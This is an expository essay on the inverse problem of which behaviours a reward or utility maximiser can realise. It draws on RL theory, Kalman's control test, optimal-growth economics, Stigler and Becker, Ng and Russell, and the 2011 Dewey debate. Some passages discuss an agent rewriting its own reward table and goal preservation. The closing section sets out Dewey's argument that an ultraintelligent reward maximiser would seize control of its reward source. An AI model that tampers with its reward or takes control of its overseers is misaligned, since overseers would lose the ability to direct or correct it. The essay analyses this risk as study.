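# Which behaviours reward-maximising agents can realise, and whether they have a fixed objective

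## Policies, rewards and what it means to realise a behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards how to act. The agent, which may be a computer program, a robot or a model of an animal, repeatedly takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number, the reward. In the standard theory, the agent aims to maximise its total reward. Economists use a closely related model when they describe a person as maximising utility.

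Models of this kind may seem to exclude nothing, because a theorist who can freely choose the rewards, the agent's beliefs and its memory can present almost any behaviour as the best way to collect reward. This raises two questions. The first is which behaviours a reward maximiser can produce, and which of these are ruled out when the theorist's choices are restricted. The second is what it means to call a system an optimiser with a fixed objective if nearly every behaviour maximises something.

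### Histories, policies and environments

After each action by the agent, the environment returns an observation. The sequence of all actions and observations so far is the history. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history, including histories that the policy itself would never bring about. A chess player's policy, for example, covers positions that could arise only from the player's own blunder. The policy is therefore the agent's complete input-output behaviour. The environment is also a rule, which gives the probability of each observation after every history and action. Together the two rules determine how likely each history is. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, calculate this probability by multiplying together the policy's probability for each action and the environment's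 probability for each observation in the history.

Most textbooks assume more structure. They give the environment a state, which describes its present condition and has the Markov property, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and the action. The agent often cannot see that state, as *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, and may do better to construct its own state from its history. The agent's internal state is whatever it carries from one step to the next, such as memory or current beliefs. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy picks an action based on the internal state, and an update function then computes the next internal state from the old one, the action and the new observation. The past can affect the agent's actions only through its internal state, a point that *Reinforcement Learning, Bit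 by Bit* (2021) builds into its definition of an agent. When observations fully reveal the environment's state, Murphy uses one symbol for both kinds of state, and the model becomes a Markov decision process. This shorthand is harmless in many problems, but it hides the difference between the environment's state and the agent's memory, and some behaviours depend on that difference.

Each step also carries a number, the reward. Since the interaction may go on for ever, theorists usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the sum stays finite. The expected return of a policy π is

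V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ],

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and E averages over the histories that π and the environment generate. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away weighs about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

A utility function scores whole histories or outcomes. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, score the history so far at each step and add up the discounted scores. Reward is then the special case in which the score equals the last reward received. (Whether the number should reach the agent from outside or come from a function of the agent's own was the subject of a dispute in 2011.)

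In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the ranking of policies it helps to produce. Doubling every reward leaves that ranking unchanged. Abel and Ho compare the rewards to the syntax of a sentence and the ranking to its meaning, since two sentences of different form can mean the same thing.

An agent rarely knows which environment it is in. Its prior assigns a probability to each possible environment before the agent has observed anything, and the agent maximises its expected return averaged over all of them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write this average as a mixture, ξ = Σ w(ν)ν, where w(ν) is the weight on environment ν. Two agents with the same reward can behave differently just because their priors differ. For example, an agent that is nearly certain the left-hand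 door opens onto a cliff will take the right-hand door, and if it is wrong, it may never find out.

### One optimum among many, or the only one

Leike and Hutter call a policy optimal if, after every history, it attains the highest expected return still available. More than one policy can be optimal, because the theory does not specify which action to choose when two tie for best.

For that reason, the statement that a behaviour maximises a reward is ambiguous. It may mean that the behaviour is one of the optimal ones, possibly of many. A choice of reward, beliefs and memory that makes a behaviour optimal realises it. Or the statement may mean that the behaviour is the only optimal one, in which case the choice specifies it. A designer may also want every behaviour in a set to be optimal and every behaviour outside it to be suboptimal, as when a delivery firm accepts either of two routes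 and no others. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study this requirement in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* under the name "set of acceptable policies". They use "realize" for meeting it, which is much stricter than realising a behaviour in the sense above. Specifying one behaviour is the special case of a set with a single member.

A reward of 0 at every step trivially realises every behaviour, because every policy collects 0 and is therefore optimal. Any other constant reward c has the same effect if the agent cannot shorten or prolong the interaction, because every policy then collects c/(1 − γ). *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. In this maze, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, and an observer cannot distinguish a mouse that wanders from one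 that is pursuing cheese.

Constant rewards are a practical problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) calls such solutions degenerate and uninformative. Researchers therefore impose further conditions. One method, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), takes a baseline policy that is known or assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators and looks for the reward that maximises the difference in return between the two, which is zero under a constant reward.

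### A machine that should alternate

A machine has two buttons, A and B, in a world with only one state, so it observes the same thing at every step. It should press A, B, A, B and so on for ever.

Suppose the reward depends only on which button is pressed, with a for A and b for B. Always pressing A returns a + γa + γ²a + … = a/(1 − γ), while alternating returns a + γb + γ²a + … = (a + γb)/(1 − γ²). Always-A therefore returns γ(a − b)/(1 − γ²) more, which is positive whenever a > b. With a = 1, b = 0 and γ = 0.9, always-A earns 10 and alternation about 5.26. If b > a, always-B is better than alternation for the same reason. If a = b, the reward is constant, so alternation is optimal, but so is every other behaviour. A reward that depends only on the button can therefore realise alternation but cannot specify it. Improving the machine's memory without changing the reward does not help. A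 machine that remembered every press could alternate, but alternation would still earn no more than the best alternative.

The machine now has one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and flips after every press, and the reward depends on both the bit and the button pressed.

| Bit | Reward for pressing A | Reward for pressing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Alternation receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. A policy that presses the wrong button at step t loses γᵗ⁻¹ and cannot recover it later, since the bit flips regardless. Alternation is therefore now the only optimal policy for any discount factor between 0 and 1. The table resembles a reward function in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), which gives +1 for the prescribed action in each state and −1 for any other. That method works for every deterministic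 policy that depends only on the current state, and adding the bit to the state makes alternation such a policy.

The choice of bit also determines which press is optimal after a slip. Suppose the machine presses B by mistake at the first step. With the flipping bit, the optimal press at step two is B again, because step two is B's turn. If the bit instead recorded the last button, with 1 for A and 0 for B or no press yet, the same table would make A optimal at step two. Both machines press A, B, A, B if they make no mistakes, but they follow different policies, because a policy covers every history. Whether a reward separates them depends on the definition of optimality. Leike and Hutter require the best action after every history, including those with slips. Abel and colleagues compare expected returns from the start, so two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches must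 tie. Under that definition, the table fixes the sequence of presses but not what the machine does after a slip.

The reward depends on the bit to distinguish an A that is due from one that is not, and the machine needs the bit to choose its action. Suppose the reward still follows the table but the machine cannot read the bit and remembers nothing else. It must then press A with some fixed probability p at every step, for an expected return of (p + γ(1 − p))/(1 − γ²). This is largest at p = 1, where the machine always presses A and collects the reward at every other step, for a return of about 5.26 instead of 10. The reward still singles out alternation, but the machine cannot carry it out.

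*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a general version of the device, the reward machine, which is a small automaton that changes state as events occur. A reward that is not Markov in the states of the world can be Markov in pairs of a world state and an automaton state. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) shows that an agent maximising such a reward needs no more memory than the automaton has. But a finite automaton cannot count without limit, so no fixed number of bits is enough for a machine that should press B at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and A at all others. Bowling and colleagues show that unlimited memory makes it possible to turn any utility function over histories into a reward. The reward at each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history, so the undiscounted rewards add up to the total change in utility. This requires a complete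 memory of the history, which a bounded agent may not have.

### What "a fixed objective" could mean

The alternating machine also shows why the phrase "has a fixed objective" needs care. On the weakest reading, it means only that an observer can describe the behaviour as maximising one unchanging function. The reward table provides such a description for anything that presses A, B, A, B, including a clockwork toy. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "behavioural objective" for the objective that a system appears, from its behaviour, to optimise. Hubinger and colleagues grant that even a brick or a bottle cap arguably has one, namely a function that gives 1 if the object does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, but they consider it neither interesting nor useful to know that a bottle cap maximises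 this function.

A stronger reading concerns the mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that internally searches possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. An engineer could build the alternating machine with or without such an objective. A rule-following build contains only the instruction to press A on 0 and B on 1. A table-reading build contains the reward table, compares the two entries in the current row and presses the button with the larger one. Both builds press the same buttons, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from the presses alone. But swapping the 1s and 0s in the table-reading build would make it start with B, and the rule-following build has no such numbers to swap. Psychologists use a related intervention on animals. In the version Abel and Ho describe, an experimenter moves the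 water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old location, psychologists take that as evidence that it represents a goal and is doing more than repeating a habit.

The most demanding reading is about what a system would do if it could change its own standard. Give the table-reading machine a third button, C, which gives no reward and rewrites the table so that every later press of A or B gives a reward of 2. Let γ be 0.9 again. If the machine scores future rewards with the table in force at the time, pressing C at once is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 and alternating is worth 10, so it presses C. If it scores them with its present table, pressing C is worth at most 9, so it does not press C. Both machines represent an objective and consult it, but only the one that uses its present table would keep that objective. Everitt and colleagues study this situation with agents whose actions select their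 own next utility function. They start from Omohundro's 2008 argument that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions pursue it too.

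## Inverse problems in control theory and economics, 1963 to 2000

An inverse problem starts with a behaviour and looks for an objective that the behaviour maximises, whereas an engineer who builds the table-reading machine starts with an objective and obtains a behaviour. Control theorists call an objective a criterion, or a cost if they minimise it. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) took a policy and the constraints on a system as given and looked for the criterion functions that lead to that policy. Their ten-page memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, solves the problem in some simple cases.

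If any objective is allowed, the problem is too easy, because a function like the bottle cap's is always available. Later researchers learned more by accepting only objectives of a particular form, and they found that some behaviours have no objective of that form.

### Kalman's test for a control law

The engineer and mathematician Rudolf Kalman obtained the best-known early result in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). A control law is a policy that computes the control, such as a force or a voltage, from the system's current state. Kalman assumed linear dynamics, a single control u, and a cost that adds up u² plus a quadratic function of the state over unlimited time, without discounting. He required the quadratic function never to be negative, so being away from rest can never reduce the cost.

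Take a cart of unit mass on a frictionless track. Its distance from a target is y, its speed is v, and the control u is the force on it. Consider the laws

u = −ky − cv,

with k and c positive. A spring of stiffness k and a shock absorber of strength c would push the cart in the same way. Every such law is stable, meaning that the cart eventually comes to rest at the target from any start.

Kalman's test uses a quantity called the return difference. Imagine cutting the loop at the point where the controller's output reaches the cart, and feeding the cart a force that oscillates with amplitude 1 and frequency ω. The cart moves, the controller responds to the movement, and a second oscillation of the same frequency arrives at the other side of the cut. The return difference F(ω) is the oscillation sent minus the oscillation returned, written as a complex number to record both size and timing.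 For the cart,

F(ω) = 1 − k/ω² − ic/ω, so |F(ω)|² = 1 + (c² − 2k)/ω² + k²/ω⁴.

Kalman proved that a stable law is optimal for some cost of his form only if |F(ω)| is at least 1 at every frequency. The converse holds under mild technical conditions. Feedback divides the effect of a disturbance by |F(ω)|, so a law that fails this test makes disturbances at some frequencies worse than they would be with no control.

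With k = 1 and c = 2, |F(ω)|² = 1 + 2/ω² + 1/ω⁴. This exceeds 1 at every frequency, so the law passes the test, and it is optimal for the cost y² + 2v² + u², added up over time. With k = 1 and c = 1, |F(ω)|² = 1 − 1/ω² + 1/ω⁴. At ω = √2 this equals 0.75, so |F| is about 0.87 and the law fails. Even so, the cart's motion does not look irrational. Released from rest, the cart overshoots the target by about 16 per cent of its starting distance, swings back and settles.

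It is easy to see what the failing law lacks. For any motion that ends at rest at the target,

∫ (y² − v² + u²) dt = C + ∫ (u + y + v)² dt,

where C depends only on the starting position and speed. The second integral is zero when u = −y − v and positive otherwise. The failing law is therefore the only optimal one for the cost on the left, but that cost contains −v², a credit for moving fast. For general k and c, the matching weight on v² is c² − 2k, the same expression that appears in |F(ω)|². Kalman's condition excludes the lightly damped carts because his costs may not pay the cart for speed.

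The law is also optimal for the cost (u + y + v)², which includes no credit for anything. But this cost only restates the law, and Kalman's form excludes it because it contains products of the control and the state.

A wider class of costs readmits some of the excluded laws. With k = 1 and c = 1.3, the cart fails Kalman's test, since 1.69 is less than 2. Now let the cost of control be u⁴ instead of u², write h for y + 1.3v, and let the cost of the state be

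q = 3h⁴ − (4/1.3)h³v − 8y³v,

which is positive everywhere except at rest on the target. Define W = h⁴/1.3 + 2y⁴. Differentiating W along the cart's motion gives

q + u⁴ + dW/dt = u⁴ + 4h³u + 3h⁴ = (u + h)²(u² − 2uh + 3h²).

The right-hand side is zero when u = −h and positive for any other force, so the total cost is lowest when the controller follows u = −y − 1.3v exactly. No quadratic cost makes this behaviour optimal, but a quartic cost makes it the only optimum, so the lack of a quadratic objective does not show that the cart optimises nothing.

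### Growth paths of any shape

Economists encountered the inverse problem in the theory of optimal growth. A planner has a stock of capital x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and chooses next period's stock y. The choice yields a utility u(x, y) in the current period, and the planner maximises the discounted sum of these utilities. The optimal policy is a function h that maps each period's stock to the next, so the starting stock x determines the whole path x, h(x), h(h(x)) and so on.

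Growth theorists require u to be concave, meaning that an average of two plans must give at least the average of their utilities. This expresses a dislike of extremes. In *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986) proved that a planner with such tastes need not settle down to a steady stock if the planner is impatient. For any twice differentiable map, they constructed a growth problem, with a small enough discount factor, whose optimal policy is exactly that map.

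One such map is h(x) = 4x(1 − x), a standard example of chaos. Starting stocks of 0.300 and 0.301 stay close for a few periods, but after eight they are at 0.448 and 0.719. Either path could be the best plan of someone with perfect foresight, though an economist who observed it might attribute it to random shocks or bad planning.

In 1999 Tapan Mitra and Gerhard Sorger extended the result to every Lipschitz map. A map h is Lipschitz if it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some number L, so that |h(y) − h(x)| ≤ L|y − x| for all x and y. Such a map can have kinks, but if it is smooth, the smallest such L is its steepest slope. *Some notes on discount factor restrictions for dynamic optimization problems* (Sorger, 2008) states the theorem in a simple form: if the discount factor is at most 1/L², some growth problem has h as its optimal policy.

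The bound comes from a condition on the value function V, where V(x) is the highest discounted utility available from stock x. Since V is concave, its tangent at x lies on or above it everywhere. Let D(y; x) be the vertical gap at y between the tangent and V:

D(y; x) = V(x) + V′(x)(y − x) − V(y).

Mitra and Sorger's condition is that D(y; x) ≥ γD(h(y); h(x)) for every pair of stocks, where γ is the discount factor. Now try V(x) = −x²/2. Its slope at x is −x, and the gap simplifies to D(y; x) = (y − x)²/2. The condition becomes

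(y − x)² ≥ γ(h(y) − h(x))².

The right-hand side is at most γL²(y − x)², so the inequality holds whenever γ ≤ 1/L².

A utility function that does the job can be written down. Let

u(x, y) = the minimum over z of [ z²/2 − zx − γh(z)²/2 + γh(z)y ],

where z runs over all stocks. For each fixed z, the bracket is linear in x and y, and a minimum of linear functions is concave, as the theory requires. Rearranging gives

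u(x, y) + γV(y) = V(x) + the minimum over z of ½[ (z − x)² − γ(h(z) − y)² ].

The left-hand side is what the planner gets by moving to y now and planning optimally afterwards. If y = h(x), the inequality above ensures that the last bracket is never negative, and it is zero at z = x, so the planner gets exactly V(x). For any other y, setting z = x shows that the planner gets at most V(x) − ½γ(y − h(x))². Following h is therefore the only optimal plan, so the construction specifies the behaviour as well as realising it.

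In this form the planner would prefer a smaller stock, which is odd for capital. Adding mx − γmy to the utility, with m greater than 1, fixes this. Over the whole path the added terms cancel, leaving only m times the starting stock, which the planner cannot change, so the optimal policy stays the same.

The map 4x(1 − x) is steepest at the two ends, where its slope has magnitude 4, so a discount factor of 1/16 is small enough. The tent map, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, is also chaotic. Boldrin and Montrucchio's theorem does not cover it because it has a kink, but its slope never exceeds 2 in magnitude, so a discount factor of 1/4 is small enough.

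The discount factor matters here because the utility must be concave. Without that requirement, the utility −(y − h(x))² would make any map h the only optimal policy at any discount factor. This utility is highest at the points (x, y) on the graph of h. If it were concave, the average of any two of those points would also lie on the graph, which is true only when the graph is a straight line.

### What patience rules out

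The bound 1/L² guarantees that a suitable growth problem exists, but a more patient planner with a different value function might follow the same map. Sorger reviews several upper limits on the discount factor. One uses topological entropy, which measures how fast the number of distinguishable paths grows when an observer can see stocks only with limited precision. For a map with entropy κ, earlier theorems show that the discount factor is at most e^(−κ). Sorger tightens this limit to e^(−2κ) for value functions whose slope does not change too abruptly.

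Both chaotic maps have entropy ln 2, so the sharper ceiling is 1/4 for each. For the tent map this equals the guarantee, so 1/4 is the highest discount factor a planner following that map can have. For 4x(1 − x) there is still a gap between the guarantee of 1/16 and the ceiling of 1/4, but another ceiling in Sorger's survey closes it for smooth problems. This ceiling is e^(−2λ), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby paths separate. A planner who starts with a stock of 0 stays there, but neighbouring paths move away by a factor of 4 each period, so λ = ln 4 on that path and the ceiling is 1/16.

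Cycles allow a more direct calculation. Suppose the planner moves from a low stock to a middle one, then to a high one, and back to the low one. Let p be the distance from low to middle and q the distance from middle to high. With V(x) = −x²/2, the distance between two stocks must be at least √γ times the distance between their successors. The low and middle stocks become the middle and high ones, so p ≥ √γ q. The middle and high stocks become the high and low ones, so q ≥ √γ(p + q). Putting the first inequality into the second gives

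1 ≥ √γ(1 + √γ).

This requires √γ ≤ (√5 − 1)/2, or γ ≤ (3 − √5)/2, which is about 0.382.

No other concave problem allows the cycle to be optimal at a higher discount factor. Mitra (1996) and Nishimura and Yano (1996), in *On the least upper bound of discount factors…*, proved this independently. Nishimura and Yano attach a path of prices to the cycle and show that the cycle can be optimal exactly when a system of linear equations has a solution. Deng, Khan and Mitra (2020), in *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model*, start from this bound. In the two-sector economy they study, whether the cycle can be optimal depends on the productivity of labour and the depreciation of capital as well as the discount factor.

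These discount factors are low for real planners. For a planner with an annual factor of 0.95, the discount factor falls to 0.382 only after almost 19 years. Such a planner could follow a three-period cycle only if each period lasted at least that long, and the map 4x(1 − x) only with periods of about 54 years. The theorem that "anything" can be optimal is therefore of limited help in explaining yearly business cycles, at least in models with one stock and concave utility.

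A planner can alternate between two stocks at any discount factor below 1, because the distance between the stocks is the same every period. The map h(x) = 1 − x produces this alternation, and its L is 1. Sorger shows more generally that a cycle length that is a power of two does not by itself imply an upper limit on the discount factor. Cycles of length four come in four types, which differ in the order in which they visit the stocks. One type is compatible with any discount factor below 1, but the other three require an even lower discount factor than a cycle of length three does.

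### Fixed tastes and hidden stocks

Growth theorists varied the utility function and the discount factor to fit a behaviour, whereas Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, kept the utility function fixed and varied what the person carries from one period to the next. They argue that economists can usefully treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. In their view, when behaviour changes or differs, economists should look for differences in prices and incomes, including implicit prices.

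Stigler and Becker's argument assumes that a household's fixed utility function applies to what they call commodities, such as music appreciation or health, rather than to market goods. The household produces these commodities using market goods, time and skill. Each commodity has a shadow price, which is the cost to that household of producing one more unit. Two people with the same tastes and income can face very different shadow prices.

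Stigler and Becker's main example is music. Alfred Marshall, a founder of modern economics, had observed that people who hear more good music come to like it more. Stigler and Becker explain this apparent change in taste without assuming that tastes change. In their model, appreciation depends on the hours spent listening and on a stock of "music capital", which past listening and education build up. A larger stock makes each hour more productive and so lowers the shadow price of appreciation. The listener then consumes more of it, just as people buy more of a good when its price falls.

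For example, suppose appreciation equals skill times hours, ignoring the value of today's listening as training for the future. If skill doubles, a unit of appreciation takes half as many hours. How much more appreciation the listener then wants depends on the elasticity of demand, which here is the percentage rise in the amount demanded for each 1 per cent fall in the hours a unit takes. If the elasticity is constant at 2, appreciation quadruples and hours double. If it is constant at 0.5, appreciation rises by a factor of 1.41 and hours fall to 0.71 of what they were.

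Heroin works in the opposite way. The user wants euphoria, but past euphoria reduces the stock that helps to produce more of it, so the same dose has less effect.

| Case | Stock | Elasticity | Commodity enjoyed | Input used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | doubles | 2 | appreciation × 4 | hours × 2 |
| Music | doubles | 0.5 | appreciation × 1.41 | hours × 0.71 |
| Heroin | halves | 0.5 | euphoria × 0.71 | heroin × 1.41 |
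| Heroin | halves | 2 | euphoria × 0.25 | heroin × 0.5 |

The third row describes an addict whose use grows while the pleasure from it shrinks, with no change in taste. In Stigler and Becker's model, price-insensitive demand makes heroin addictive, which reverses the common claim that addiction makes demand insensitive to price. Time spent listening to music, by contrast, is more likely to grow if demand is sensitive to price.

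They treat habit in a similar way. A shopper may keep going to the same shop because searching for the lowest price takes effort, rather than out of attachment to the shop. If a search costs C, the item costs p, and the price the shopper pays drifts upwards at a rate d per purchase after each search, the best number of purchases between searches is roughly √(2C/(dp)). With a search cost of £5, a price of £10 and a drift of 1 per cent, that number is ten. Similarly, older people may change their ways less than the young after a permanent change in their surroundings because they have more skills suited to the old conditions and fewer years in which to benefit from learning new ones.

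All these explanations use internal state. The listener's stock of music capital, like the alternating machine's flipping bit, allows the best action under one unchanging objective to differ over time. The listener's preferences seem to shift if an observer records only hours and prices, but an observer who also knows the stock can see that the listener maximises the same function throughout. Whether tastes are "fixed" depends on whether the tastes are for goods, such as music lessons and heroin, or for what people get from them, such as appreciation and euphoria.

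The obvious objection to such a theory is that nothing could refute it. An article in Mises Daily, published by an institute that promotes the Austrian school of economics, gives the example of someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla now. Most people would say this person's tastes have changed. According to the article, Stigler and Becker rule out such changes by definition, relabelling each one as a change in consumption capital. The writer is a committed opponent of their kind of economics, but the logical point does not depend on that, because a theorist who may invent a new stock of consumption capital to explain each unexpected choice can fit any sequence of purchases.

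Stigler and Becker partly concede this. They write that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof", since it is a claim about the world and not a proposition in logic. They want economists to judge it by how much it explains compared with its rival. They argue that an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to a change in taste stops explaining there, while one who assumes stable tastes has to keep looking for a cause. They also deny that they have merely changed the vocabulary. For example, if advertising works by making a product seem to deliver more of a commodity, then even firms in perfectly competitive commodity markets have a reason to advertise, contrary to the conventional analysis.

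Their best answer concerns addiction. An economist can estimate the elasticity of demand from how people respond to changes in input prices, without looking at how their consumption grows with experience. From that estimate, the model predicts which addictions are harmful and which are beneficial. It also predicts that a tax will reduce the use of beneficially addictive goods a lot and of harmfully addictive goods only a little. Growing heroin use combined with highly elastic demand would count against the model.

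This answer defends the models individually: each can be refuted because it specifies how the stock accumulates and what effect it has. The general thesis is harder to refute. Stigler and Becker acknowledge that stable behaviour in the face of changing prices and incomes "might contradict" their approach, and then explain such stability by the costs of searching and of acquiring new skills. If the heroin prediction failed, a defender could propose a different stock. The thesis gets its content from restrictions on the hidden stock, just as Kalman's theorem gets its content from restrictions on the cost.

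### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem for any Markov decision process with finitely many states. They asked for all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. They suggested that a machine could learn a skill from an expert by recovering the expert's reward, and that a scientist could find out what reward a natural system maximises.

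Let the reward depend only on the state, and list the rewards of the N states in a column R. Rename the actions so that the given policy takes action 1 in every state. (Action 1 may mean "left" in one state and "right" in another.) The table P₁ lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action 1, and P_a does the same for another action a. The expected returns V under the policy satisfy V = R + γP₁V, since each state's return is its reward plus the discounted return of whatever follows. Solving for V gives

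V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows how the condition follows. The policy is optimal if no other action in any state leads to a better return. The immediate reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels, and only the expected return from the next state remains: P₁V must be at least P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition,

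(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

where the inequality applies to each state separately. If it is strict everywhere, the policy is the only optimal one.

Suppose a robot can move between a dock and a yard, with one action leading to each. Its reward is d at the dock and y in the yard, and it always chooses the dock. With discount factor γ, its return is d/(1 − γ) from the dock and y + γd/(1 − γ) from the yard. The difference is d − y, so the condition for this behaviour to be optimal reduces to d ≥ y, whatever the discount factor. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, and so do 100 and 0, or −4.9 and −5. An observer who sees only the robot's movements therefore cannot tell whether the dock's reward is positive, or negative and slightly higher than the yard's.

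Now suppose the robot changes place at every step. At the dock, the condition requires the return from the yard to be at least as high as the return from the dock. In the yard it requires the reverse, so the two returns must be equal, which means d = y. Only constant rewards realise this behaviour, so no reward on states alone can specify it. A reward that also depends on the action can specify it by giving 1 for moving and 0 for staying.

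The condition consists of linear inequalities, so if two rewards satisfy it, their sum and any positive multiple of either do too. To avoid the zero reward and choose among the rest, Ng and Russell prefer rewards under which a single departure from the policy loses as much reward as possible. They also limit the size of the rewards and penalise large ones. If the robot that stays at the dock has rewards between −1 and 1, and the penalty is small, this rule selects 1 for the dock and −1 for the yard. The rule is a sensible convention, but the robot's behaviour doesn't support choosing −1 over 0 for the yard.

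More observations of the same behaviour in the same surroundings do not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how large the remaining freedom is for an agent that earns a bonus for keeping its choices random and therefore takes better actions more often, but not always. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and the bonus has weight 1, every reward of the form

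r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly the observed behaviour, where s′ is the next state and v is any function of the state at all. Each choice of v gives another explanation. To narrow them down, an observer has to change the agent's circumstances. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward itself stays the same. They assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions; an observer who must infer the planning method as well can conclude much less.

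## The 2011 dispute over reward maximisers and utility maximisers

In Ng and Russell's problem, each state has a fixed reward that the robot cannot change. A physical machine usually receives its reward through something in the world, such as a sensor or a person with a button, and it may be able to interfere with that source. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), the AI researcher Daniel Dewey argued that this possibility makes reward a poor way to give goals to ultraintelligent machines, which are far more capable than any person.

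Dewey presented the paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence, but a longer draft was already circulating in April 2011. In the draft he claimed that utility maximisers can behave in any way, while ultraintelligent reward maximisers share one characteristic, undesirable behaviour. Several readers answered that reward maximisers can also behave in any way. Much of the argument took place in Tim Tyler's online thread *Learning What to Value* (2011), which had the same title as the paper.

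### Two rules for choosing an action

Dewey started from AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI has unlimited computing power and maximises reward in an environment it does not know in advance. It receives its reward as part of each observation.

Suppose the interaction lasts m steps. Let h be the history before step k, and let H be a complete history of m steps that begins with h. The reward maximiser takes the action

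a* = arg max over a of Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) P(H | h, a),

where the sum runs over all the possible complete histories H, and rₖ to rₘ are the rewards recorded in H from step k onwards. P(H | h, a) is the probability the agent gives to H if it takes action a now and chooses its later actions by the same rule. "Arg max" picks the action for which the sum is largest.

Dewey's alternative is the observation-utility maximiser, or O-maximiser. It takes the action

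a* = arg max over a of Σ U(H) P(H | h, a),

where U is the agent's own utility function.

Every reward maximiser is also an O-maximiser, because U can be the sum of the rewards in the history. The dispute was about whether every O-maximiser is also a reward maximiser. A designer can write any U into the second formula, but can adjust only P, the agent's beliefs, in the first. Tyler made a similar point in the thread, that an agent whose rewards come from the environment has to work out its goal from the reward signal, while a designer can build a goal directly into a utility maximiser.

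### Any agent as an O-maximiser

The draft contains a short proof that any agent can be written as an O-maximiser. Take an agent A, and let A(h) be the action it takes after history h. Define A's indicator utility function U(H) as 1 if every action in H is the one A prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise. An O-maximiser with this function is certain to score 1 if it acts as A does at every step and 0 if it ever departs from A, so it behaves exactly like A. Dewey presented this as a trivial construction and concluded from it only that no behaviour is characteristic of O-maximisers as a class.

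The proof holds whatever the agent believes. The history so far and the action determine whether the action agrees with A, so no prior can make the agent prefer to depart from A.

This construction does not single out A after a mistake. Once the agent has departed from A, every continuation scores 0, so every action is optimal, including the one A prescribes. A designer can fix this by letting U count the steps at which the agent does what A prescribes. Each departure then loses the agent a point it cannot win back, so A is the only optimal policy after every history.

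The proof also assumes that A always gives a definite action. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between two buttons. Tossing the coin is optimal only when the buttons have equal expected utility, in which case always pressing the left one is also optimal. A utility function can therefore realise this agent's behaviour but cannot specify it.

Critics in other online discussions objected that the construction is empty. In their view, the supposed O-maximiser simulates A, sees what A would do, labels that action "1" and performs it, without comparing utilities to choose the best action. The last two steps make no difference to the choice. One critic compared the utility function to a hamburger stuck on a car, which does not turn the car into a hamburger-based vehicle. Another compared it to a new file format that stores the same information as the old one in a few more bytes.

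Tyler answered that the steps the critics called irrelevant are what make the system a utility maximiser, and that the construction is meant to show that such a system exists. If the original agent, A, is computable, other programs can compute the same responses, so A is no longer needed once the O-maximiser exists. He also thought the common form useful because it lets theorists compare the utility functions of very different agents, such as a human and a machine. When a critic objected that a theory that fits every action is worthless, Tyler replied that nobody calls a universal computer useless just because it can be programmed to predict anything.

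The critics are mistaken if they mean that an O-maximiser must contain a working copy of A. If a machine should press A, B, A, B and then stop, a designer can write a U that gives 1 to that sequence and 0 to all others, and the machine can search for the highest-scoring sequence without simulating anything. But the designer had to know the behaviour to write U. Someone who does not yet know what A will do learns nothing about it from the fact that A maximises its own indicator function, and Tyler's reply does not change this. His comparison with the universal computer is apt, since knowing that a computer can run any program does not help anyone predict the output of the program it is running.

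### Seizing the source of reward

In Appendix B of the draft, "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly", Dewey argues that a reward maximiser tries to bring about futures in which it receives as much reward as possible. If it is intelligent enough, it will see that its reward comes from some person or device, and that controlling this source is a better way to get reward than doing the work the source is meant to reward.

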